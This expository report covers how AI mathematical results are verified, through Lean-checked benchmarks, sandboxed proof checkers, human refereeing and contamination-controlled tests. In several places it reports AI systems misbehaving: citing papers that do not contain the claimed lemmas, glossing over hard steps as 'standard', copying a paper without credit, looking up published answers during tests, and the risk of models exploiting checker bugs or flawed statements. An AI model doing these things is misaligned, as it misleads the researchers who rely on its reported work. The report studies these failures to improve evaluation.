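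The model works in the first environment, and only the text of its proof leaves that environment, so changes to the model's copy of Lean don't affect the later checks. A clean copy of Lean compiles the proof in the second environment. This step needs its own environment because Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles. A program called SafeVerify runs in the third environment. It compares the theorem and its definitions with the evaluator's own copy, rejects any axiom other than the three permitted ones, and rechecks every step with the kernel. Adamczewski still has to trust the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between the environments.

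FrontierMath Erdős uses a newer checker called Comparator, maintained by the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. According to Lean's page for the tool, the evaluator supplies a file with the trusted statement, the submitted proof, the names of the theorems to check and a list of permitted axioms. The evaluator can also have a second kernel, nanoda, check the proof.

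### Results on OEIS Open

The conjectures in OEIS Open come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind began with 2,649 of them and asked Gemini, Google's language model, to choose 500 that were interesting but not famous. A Gemini-based agent then wrote them in Lean. Eight were dropped for technical reasons, leaving 492.

With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, or 30%. GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The average success cost between $6 and $10, depending on the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of the same conjectures at a similar cost per success, even though it used a much more elaborate search.

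Adamczewski also tested newer models on a random subset of 100 conjectures and raised the budget to $200. Claude Fable 5 did best with 44%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 43%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 30%, because both the models and the budget changed. Across the runs, a tenfold increase in spending added about ten percentage points, with no clear sign of levelling off. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

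Adamczewski then rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, and the total fell from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. None of these seven differences came from the mathematics of a proof.

The larger doubt about these results is that most of the conjectures may have received little attention. Adamczewski thinks so, and his data support this. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the set, although there are 127 proposers. References to a sequence are only a rough measure of attention to a conjecture about it, since a paper can cite the sequence without mentioning the conjecture. A score of 30%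 or 44% therefore shows that models can prove new statements without help and at low cost, but it is weak evidence about whether they can solve problems on which mathematicians have spent years.

### Results on FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to test that harder case. Bloom picked what he considered the most interesting and difficult of the 652 open problems on his website, which yielded 68 Lean conjectures. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Fifty of the formal statements came from a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. An automated system wrote the rest, and Bloom reviewed each of those 18.

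A few of the 68 depend on one another. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has one conjecture for each value. A proof that the answer is 5 would also disprove the other two conjectures, so a single discovery could count as three successes.

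GPT-6 Astra scored 3% in September 2026 by resolving two conjectures, with one attempt per conjecture and limits of 72 hours and $300. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none, although Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each resolved more than 40% of the smaller OEIS Open set with a budget of $200. The Erdős problems are harder and better known, and some may also need background results missing from Mathlib, which the model would have to prove first.

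One of Astra's two successes was disproving a conjecture by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi about infinite graphs that are almost *bipartite*. In such a graph, removing a few connections from any finite part makes it possible to colour that part's points with two colours so that no two connected points share a colour. The three mathematicians suspected that the whole graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of removals grew with the size of the part. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if that number grows slowly enough. No system could have solved this problem on a benchmark that accepted only proofs of the original conjecture.

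Astra also disproved Erdős's problem #1, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of his open problems. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of size n is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that it need not be. The result does not count towards the score because it cost $405, which was over the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom had metered the attempt at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. They corrected the costs afterwards.

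Adamczewski and Bloom made many further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures. The computing cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture. The benchmark run alone cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per resolved conjecture.

The repeated attempts suggest that Astra solves a problem either reliably or rarely. It solved the two problems counted as its benchmark successes on every attempt, six out of six and four out of four. It solved two others in only one attempt out of three. Of the 63 conjectures it never resolved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in total. The solutions to these problems in OpenAI's October release came from the company's own runs, so they are not comparable with the scores under the $300 limit.

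### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean cannot detect a misformalization, and a single wrong character can cause one. In the Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture above, suppose someone typed "2 ≤ n" instead of "2 < n". The statement would include n = 2, which is not the sum of two primes because the smallest such sum is 4. A model could disprove the statement in a line or two, and every checker would accept it. Some of Lean's conventions cause subtler errors. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied from a paper can change meaning without any visible mistake.

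Misformalized statements do more harm when a benchmark also accepts proofs of the negation, because a system can then earn an easy point by disproving a false statement that would otherwise be impossible to solve. Adamczewski expects that OEIS Open contains some misformalized statements and that they are easier to resolve than correct ones, but he argues that they probably don't favour one model over another. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but a weaker defence of the 30% figure. Tsoukalas and colleagues had people review all 44 conjectures that their system resolved, and the reviewers found no misformalizations. Nobody has reported a similar review of the roughly 100 additional conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved.

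The risk is lower for conjectures about integer sequences, because most of them need only whole numbers and elementary operations. More complicated objects depend on long chains of definitions, and any definition in a chain could be slightly wrong.

Sometimes the original question is ambiguous, and a checker can't decide which reading was intended. Part of Erdős Problem #741 uses the word "density" for the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. Mathematicians define this share in several ways because it may keep fluctuating as the numbers grow. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. Bloom's site marks the problem as solved, but someone had to decide which definition Erdős meant.

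Claimed proofs by outsiders show why a list of technical checks is not enough. One repository announced on Lean Zulip contained a theorem named "RH", for the Riemann hypothesis, with no "sorry" and no new axioms. A theorem about something else could also meet those conditions, because a theorem's name has no logical meaning in Lean. In a December 2025 post on Lean Zulip, Jason Rute passed on Elliot Glazer's suggestion to put each open problem into its own trusted file. Anyone could then paste in a claimed proof and see whether it compiles, changes the statement or assumes extra axioms.

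*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) adds that a checked proof doesn't show that a result is new. A model could formalize an argument from an overlooked paper, and Lean would still accept it.

### Verifiers or Lean?

Epoch AI runs benchmarks of both kinds. It gives three reasons for not using Lean in FrontierMath: Open Problems, while in *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski, who works there, criticises bespoke verifiers.

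Epoch AI wanted to be able to include problems that are hard to formalize today. This is a fair reason to use verifiers for some problems. For example, it is easy to time a program but awkward to state in Lean how fast an algorithm runs. Overall, though, verifiers exclude more problems than formalization does, because most open problems ask for a proof rather than an object that a program can test.

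Epoch AI's strongest reason is that it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to write Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability because they also depend on skill with Lean. This objection will matter less as models get better at formalization, which Epoch AI also expects.

Its third concern, that Lean may contain obscure bugs that AI systems could exploit, seems the weakest of the three. Lean has had bugs, but many people use and test its kernel, and evaluators can check the same proof with other kernels. A custom verifier usually has only a few reviewers and no independent second version.

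Adamczewski's complaint that hand-written verifiers are prone to error is well supported, since Epoch AI had to withdraw two of them. Lean still requires careful work on each problem, because someone has to write each formal statement, and five of those in OEIS Open were defective. But a formal statement is usually shorter than a verifier and easier for another mathematician to read.

He also objects that passing a verifier is evidence rather than proof. This is true of closed forms and of Epoch AI's numerical tests, but not of every construction. For example, a Hadamard matrix that passes an exact check is a complete proof that such a matrix exists. A verifier is better for such problems because the model does not have to write Lean. Formal proof is better for general statements and for questions where the answer might be that the object sought does not exist.

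### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of Lean checking so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a printed version would be far too long for any person to check.

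The next day, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the Mathlib library, endorsed a joint statement. It expressed "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the formal statement and the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Xataka applies these questions to this case.

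The statement came from Mathlib rather than from Alpöge. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal version of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared. This greatly reduces the risk of misformalization, because the people who wrote the statement had no proof to fit it to.

Dozens of people independently compiled the library and obtained the same proof file, TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland kept a public log of the checks. By 22 November, it showed that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, it also showed that a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the proof file byte for byte. Comparator and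 a second tool confirmed that the theorems matched their intended statements.

To guard against a bug in Lean's kernel, the reviewers ran the proof through independent checkers written in other programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers checked an exported copy of the proof containing only the logical steps, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

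Two further checks with Lean's official kernel were still running on 22 November, but the kernel had already accepted each file separately. The library also proves a generalized version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that this result does not automatically extend to wider classes of functions.

Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, and Alpöge admits that parts of it lie outside his expertise. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

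The Lean check also does not show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach over about six weeks, and that Claude went well beyond him near the end. The result is a very well-tested positive label for one answer, but it cannot be used to estimate how often Claude solves problems of this kind, because Alpöge guided the work and nobody fixed a budget or a list of problems in advance.

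## Grading by human experts

AI systems usually write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean cannot check. A mathematician refereeing such a proof has to decide whether the argument is correct, whether it answers the question the proposer meant to ask, and whether anyone has published the result before. Even when a proof is formal, people have to judge the last two.

### Google DeepMind's sweep of the Erdős problems

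A Google DeepMind study shows how much these extra judgments can change a result. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The team could not have read all 700 answers, so they relied on Aletheia's review of its own proofs, which uses a language model and passed 212 answers as potentially correct.

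A group of mathematicians, most of them working outside their own fields, then went through the 212 answers quickly. They knew this would make their judgments noisier. They passed 27 candidates on to a smaller group of specialists, who checked them carefully and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a correct result was new. The final counts were as follows:

| Outcome | Answers |
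|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Passed by Aletheia's filter | 212 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Graded as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

The filter's precision on the 200 graded answers was 31.5% if any valid proof counts, but 6.5% if the proof must also answer the intended question. Its recall is unknown, because the team did not grade the 488 answers that the filter rejected.

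The other 50 technically correct answers were valid solutions to the wrong problem, and many were trivial. Some misreadings came from copying errors or omissions on the website or in Erdős's writings. More often, Aletheia had used a legitimate but unintended definition of a technical term because the team had not given it the website's conventions.

Problem 75 shows how hard it can be to establish which question was intended. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's wording in that paper was flawed, so the solution did not count.

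Feng and colleagues also say that they addressed 13 problems marked open (the same 13 as in the table), 5 through seemingly new solutions and 8 through existing ones. Aletheia identified the published solution for five of the eight. For the other three, it produced its own proofs, and people later found older ones. Three of the five seemingly new solutions answer only part of a problem, so the 700 attempts produced two complete solutions that seem to be new, and one of those follows immediately from published results. The team's experts thought that none of the five would justify a research paper by itself.

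Searching the literature took the team longer than checking the mathematics. At one point they counted nine solutions as new but later reduced this to five, so at least four of the early judgments were wrong. One older solution was a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that they had answered Erdős's question. Another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

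Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs to check that it had not copied the three rediscovered proofs directly from a source. They acknowledge that the model might still have absorbed the ideas during training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". They also describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, because more old solutions may turn up.

The study is unusually open about failures, but the graders were part of the team that ran Aletheia, and they knew it had written every answer. An independent evaluation would need outside referees who don't know which system they are grading.

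### First Proof's encrypted answers

First Proof developed such an evaluation over three rounds. In February 2026, its organisers published ten questions from their own research. Each question had a proof of at most five pages that had never appeared online. The organisers encrypted the answers and posted them on the project's website (*First Proof*, 2026). Participants could see that the answers existed but could not read them, and the organisers could not quietly change an answer after seeing the submissions. They released the answers a week later.

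Encryption kept the answers secret but could not show whether a submitted proof was correct or who had come up with it. Anyone could enter, and the only grading was informal discussion on a message board. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, and they could not always tell how much the mathematicians involved had guided the AI.

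OpenAI said it had submitted the best of a few attempts for some problems, as judged by humans. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said expert feedback suggested that at least six of its ten solutions were very likely correct. Mathematicians had already identified possible gaps in at least one of those six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The organisers had warned that their ten questions were not yet a benchmark.

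### A controlled test with referees

The second round, from March to June 2026, addressed these weaknesses. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors submitted problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They could not discuss the problems with an AI system unless its provider agreed not to retain the data. Under that arrangement, they tried each problem on several leading models for up to 30 minutes. The organisers discarded one problem because a model reduced it to a known theorem, and another because a model found a paper from which the result quickly followed.

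A human expert also refereed each contributor's own solution. Before the test, contributors had to write down how new their argument was and how difficult they expected the problem to be. These records make it harder to call a problem easy in hindsight just because an AI system solved it.

The organisers ran every system themselves so that nobody could help a system or pick out its best attempts. Each system got one attempt at the ten problems and had 24 hours to finish. The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses* built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls one or more AI models many times, for instance to develop an argument and then look for errors in it. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers turned down offers to test unreleased models because they wanted results about systems that mathematicians could use.

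A technical fault left one harness without an answer to Problem 6, so there were 39 submissions rather than 40. The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, then assigned each submission two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The thirty referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They could rate a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. The editors combined the referees' recommendations into one verdict for each submission, and the top two ratings counted as a pass.

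The boundary between minor and major revisions was the hardest to define. Abouzaid and colleagues asked referees to imagine that a competent mathematician in the field had repaired the error. If the referee would trust the repair without reading it, the revision was minor. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, even if its citations were very poor.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the seven problems with a passing solution are a total across all four systems, not a 70% score for any one of them. Nine of the survey's authors helped build or lead one of the systems tested, a conflict of interest that the survey discloses. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system scored 6 out of 10. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* says it got "six or seven"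 basically right.

### What the referees found

Problem 3 shows why an answer key would not have been enough. It involves several coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have non-negative weights that add up to 1. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, however the weights are chosen. The contributors had only a partial answer, a proof of the inequality for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that it might hold up to 1/3.

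ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly at ETH Zurich, missed that range but proved the inequality for other values, including 2/k for every whole number k ≥ 6. It also found counterexamples for all values between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions and judged some of the mathematics to be new. The solution from Princeton's harness covered fewer values and included a false conjecture that no others worked, so both of its referees rejected it.

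ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA each based their solution to this problem on two lemmas that they attributed to published papers. The referees could not find the lemmas in those papers and constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that AI systems across the round often worked through routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest step, either calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain the result.

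The referees also caught copying. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places and reused its labels, but never cited it. A journal would probably have rejected a human submission for this. ProofCouncil's solution passed with minor revisions under First Proof's rules because the mathematics was correct. A passing grade in this round therefore indicates that a solution is correct, but not that it is original.

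One system solved Problem 5, on random processes, with an approach that differed from the contributors' own and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, a geometry problem that its contributor had solved in about two weeks of part-time work.

### How far referees agree

The published summaries for Problems 1 and 3 give each referee's recommendation on eight submissions. The referees agreed on seven. On the eighth, one referee called the solution essentially flawless and the other asked for minor revisions, so both passed it.

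This is encouraging, but eight submissions are too few to estimate a general rate of disagreement. The referees also worked in the same place and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, so their verdicts were not fully independent. Even perfect agreement would not rule out an error that all the referees missed.

Referees can also agree about what a proof contains and still grade it differently. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies two standards to proofs that leave out a difficult lemma, and the same proof could fail under one and pass under the other. The omission is a substantial error under its standard for olympiad solutions, but a minor one under its standard for First Proof solutions, provided that the proof states the lemma and gives a plausible route to it that nobody has shown to fail.

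Anyone who reuses the verdicts also has few correct proofs to work with. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the second round into a test for automatic graders. On the organisers' advice, it left out one system whose proofs each contained many errors. Its final set had only 16 of the 39 submissions. Of these, 13 were flawed and 3 correct, so a grader that rejected all 16 would be right 81% of the time.

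### Why every round costs as much as the last

Thirty referees working for two days add up to 60 working days, or about a day and a half per submission. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems cost $117. Even at very low wages, the referees' time would have cost far more than that.

The verdicts also don't carry over to a new system. A referee's report applies to one proof, and another system will write a different proof even if it reaches the same conclusion. First Proof publishes its solutions and referee reports after each round so that others can check its work, but later models may have seen them. A fair test of a new system therefore needs new problems as well as new reports.

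First Proof needed another thirty reviewers in October 2026 to grade five systems on ten new problems. This time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness ran from −1 to 1, and that a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. An unanswered problem scored zero and a wrong proof could score below zero, so the scoring discouraged systems from submitting bad arguments that referees would have to read.

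| System | Main model | Problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, was the system that left problems unanswered. Three of its five submitted solutions were correct, a lower success rate than that of GPT-6 Astra, which answered all ten problems and got seven right. Choosing when to answer therefore doesn't seem to have made Siege's submissions especially reliable, although five is a very small sample. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored lower than the model alone, so a harness can also make results worse.

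First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. This implies that ProofCouncil solved seven in June, whereas Castelvecchi reported six. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the scoring changed. These changes also make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better systems.

Citations remained a weakness in October. The reviewers found them adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. But between them, the systems solved all ten problems, so the organisers will probably need harder ones for the next round, which they plan for January 2027. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) had already raised the limit on the contributors' proofs to twelve pages, and harder problems with longer solutions would take referees more time.

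### Asking the people who posed the question

Another option is to send an answer to the researchers who raised the question. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract about 3,800 open problems from papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. Their system, also called Bolzano, then tried to solve each one without human guidance. Language models screened the results, and the team selected 485 as promising enough for human assessment.

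Zámečník and colleagues report that Bolzano solved 214 of the problems, or about 5.6%. For 210 of these, the figure is an estimate based partly on language models' assessments. The team say that feedback from many of the papers' authors suggests the estimates are reasonable, but they acknowledge that their own expertise doesn't cover all the fields involved.

They were stricter with 420 problems from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. They counted only results that they had checked carefully and that the papers' authors had confirmed. Four qualified, or about 1%, compared with 6.2% for the other collections. The STOC problems may have been harder, but the stricter standard probably explains part of the difference. Even here, two papers' authors reviewed only the main idea of the solution, not the full proof.

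One of these two results is a convex polynomial of degree four in two variables, with rational coefficients, that is zero or negative at exactly one point, which has at least one irrational coordinate. The researchers who posed the question in the source paper could readily judge whether this example answered it. But this kind of refereeing depends on authors replying, and most have no obligation to read unsolicited proofs.

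Nobody systematically reviewed the outputs that Bolzano's screening did not flag, so its recall, like Aletheia's, is unknown. The failures the team did see included missing assumptions, answers to weaker versions of the question, invalid arguments and rediscoveries of known results.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also used the original authors as referees, and they rejected both papers that agents had produced on their unpublished questions. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors who have already chosen an approach may judge a different one harshly. But they know why they asked their question, and a referee in an empirical field has to decide whether the experiments support the conclusion, which no proof checker can do.

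### When claims outnumber referees

All these evaluations limited how many answers people had to read, but mathematicians as a whole can't do that. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between March and August 2026. The share whose authors disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution by AI rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. The true share could be higher, since some authors may not have disclosed their use of AI.

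A language model labelled 510 (71%) of the 717 records of named open problems in these papers as fully resolved, based on the authors' own descriptions. Nobody independently checked the mathematics for the study, so the 71% reflects what authors claim and is not comparable with a First Proof score.

OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts put the same pressure on referees all at once. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. For that reason, and because some of the results are only partial solutions, the number of families is not a count of solved problems, and dividing it by the roughly 4,000 problems attempted would not give a success rate.

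Many of the proofs in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts come with Lean versions, which greatly reduces the work for referees. But Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per submission, refereeing all the manuscripts would take about 1,100 working days, or about 37 for each of First Proof's thirty referees. This is probably an underestimate, since First Proof only chose problems with short known solutions.

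OpenAI says that its own internal audit found the errors behind the three withdrawals and 14 revisions. These affected 2.4% of the manuscripts, which is a minimum for the share with faults because it includes only what the company found and corrected soon after publication. The figure is also a poor measure of how many main results are wrong, since some of the 14 revisions only clarified statements or fixed citations.

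It is also unclear how much outside review the results received before publication. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed them. The second account seems more plausible, given how much remained unverified.

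Even a careful referee could not tell from the manuscripts how the model produced them. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, who kept the public log of checks on the Riemann proof, said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. First Proof avoided this problem by running the systems itself and publishing the logs.

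## Answers withheld from the model or learned later

Refereeing each new proof can take days. An evaluator can save much of this effort by using answers that other people produce anyway. In a *retrospective* test, the model attempts a problem that somebody solved after the model's training ended, so the model should not have the answer. In a *prospective* test, the model submits a prediction before the answer exists, and the evaluator grades it when the answer arrives. *Apodex Discovery* uses the same terms, but its definition of retrospective covers any test in which the evaluator withholds a known outcome, whatever the outcome's date. A test using First Proof's unpublished proofs would be retrospective in this broader sense.

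### Problems solved after training ended

Yao and colleagues built a benchmark called OpenFrontiers-Bench from 200 mathematics problems, each with a statement in Lean. Mathematicians or AI systems solved 110 of them during 2026, and the other 90 are still open. To include a solved problem, Yao and colleagues needed evidence that someone had posed it publicly before the solution appeared. The solution also had to settle the whole question rather than a special case. They sorted the solutions into three tiers:

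- *Tier A* (85 problems): Yao and colleagues checked the solution themselves. They compiled a complete Lean proof for 75 problems and recomputed a finite object, such as a counterexample, for the other 10. Four of the 85 solutions depend on a stated condition.
- *Tier B* (21 problems): a complete solution exists, and the original problem list, a publication or an independent proof supports it, but Yao and colleagues did not verify it.
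- *Tier C* (4 problems): someone has claimed a solution that still awaits verification.

The benchmark therefore relies on other people's verdicts, or on unconfirmed claims, for 25 of its 110 solutions.

Two AI agents reviewed each Lean statement. One compared it with the original question, and the other looked for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. They found no problems in 139 statements and only minor ones in the other 61. A stronger check, proving the Lean statement with its known answer, is possible only for solved problems. Yao and colleagues did this for 50 of them, using a public proof or a recomputed object. These proofs would probably have failed if the statements were badly wrong.

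The answers to solved problems can also leak to the models. Yao and colleagues withheld at least 35 of the source files they drew on because each recorded the answer to a solved problem. They also rewrote comments in 47 of their own files because the wording hinted at the answer.

### Results with and without web access

Yao and colleagues tested seven models on 50 of the problems, 40 solved (all from Tier A) and 10 open. The models had three hours per problem and worked under three conditions. In the *closed-book* condition, they could run Lean and Python but could not look anything up. With *frozen retrieval*, they could also search papers, Wikipedia and mathematics forums, but only for material public before 6 January 2026, when none of the solutions had appeared. With *live web* access, they could read anything online.

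The table shows how many of the 40 solved problems each model solved. An answer counted only if two Lean checkers accepted the proof. The last column leaves out problems whose solutions might already have been available to the model.

| Model | Closed book | Frozen retrieval | Live web | Closed book, after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 5 | 27 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 3 of 30 |
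| Kimi K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 3 of 33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 19 |

Models scored high with live web access mostly because they looked up the answers. Across all runs, they solved problems 181 times with live access, and in 167 of those attempts they had fetched a page with the solution. Erdős Problem #152, for example, has had a public Lean proof since April 2026. Models solved it in none of 28 attempts without live access and in 11 of 14 with it, each time after opening the problem's page or a forum thread that links to the proof.

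Access to older literature through frozen retrieval did not help much. Four of the seven models in the table solved slightly fewer problems with it than without it, and only GLM-5.3 solved more.

The closed-book scores also depend on whether a model keeps working. For the results in the table, the testing software restarted models that stopped early. In separate runs without restarts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically stopped in under half a minute and solved none of the 40 problems, while GPT-6.1 Sol solved two. A test that lets models stop early may therefore underestimate what they can prove.

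In three of the live-web runs, both checkers accepted a proof of a problem that the benchmark listed as open. Yao and colleagues say that no model solved an open problem that lacked a published solution, so at least one of the ten problems listed as open had presumably been solved by the time of the test.

### Contamination through a model's own developer

A solution date after the end of a model's training does not rule out contamination. For 55 of the 110 solved problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and 46 of those solutions credit OpenAI models. A developer has its own model's solution before the public does, and could have used it, or other output from the same model, to train the next one. Even without such training, solving a problem that a closely related model has already solved is little evidence of a new ability.

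For each model, Yao and colleagues therefore exclude every problem whose key mathematics came from the same developer's models and every problem whose solution appeared by the end of the model's training. If the developer has not published a training cutoff, they use the model's release date instead.

The rule leaves only 15 of the 40 solved problems for an OpenAI model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026, compared with 30 for an Anthropic model with the same cutoff. It leaves only five for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came out in September. The scores in the last column of the table are not comparable between models, because each model has a different set of problems.

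GPT-6.1 Sol solved 4 of its 15 remaining problems (27%) and 3 of the 25 that the rule removed (12%). The remaining 15 include the three problems that models solved most often, so earlier exposure could still have had an effect.

The rule also depends on what people disclose. For 36 of the 110 problems, the published solution mentions help from AI but credits people with the main idea, and the rule keeps these problems. For another 19, the solution mentions no AI, but people may still have used it. The rule can also be too strict, because it removes problems that a new model might have solved without seeing the earlier solution.

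The supply of suitable problems may shrink as AI improves. AI systems provided the key mathematics for 14 of the 34 solutions from the first half of 2026 (41%) and 41 of the 76 from July to September (54%). An evaluator can keep adding newer problems, but Abram warns that papers from different months may differ in difficulty, topic and quality. Scores could then change because the problems are different rather than because the models are.

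### Sealed predictions in structural biology

Prospective tests avoid this kind of contamination. The best-established example is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994. Its entrants predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, mostly from their sequences of chemical building blocks. Laboratories then provide the measured shapes. According to CASP (2026), the 2026 round was to work as follows:

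1. Until 10 July, laboratories told the organisers about structures they expected to make public before September.
2. From late April to the end of July, the organisers published the sequences of the molecules they had chosen, which they call targets.
3. Research groups submitted predicted structures until the end of August.
4. Laboratories delivered the measured structures by 1 September.
5. Independent assessors compared the predictions with the measurements, for publication at the end of November.

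CASP requires the laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints, conference material and public databases until the predictions are in. It tells them that the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of such structures, holds back a designated target for eight weeks. CASP ensures that entrants commit to their predictions before they can see the answers, although laboratories may already have some of the structures when the predictions begin.

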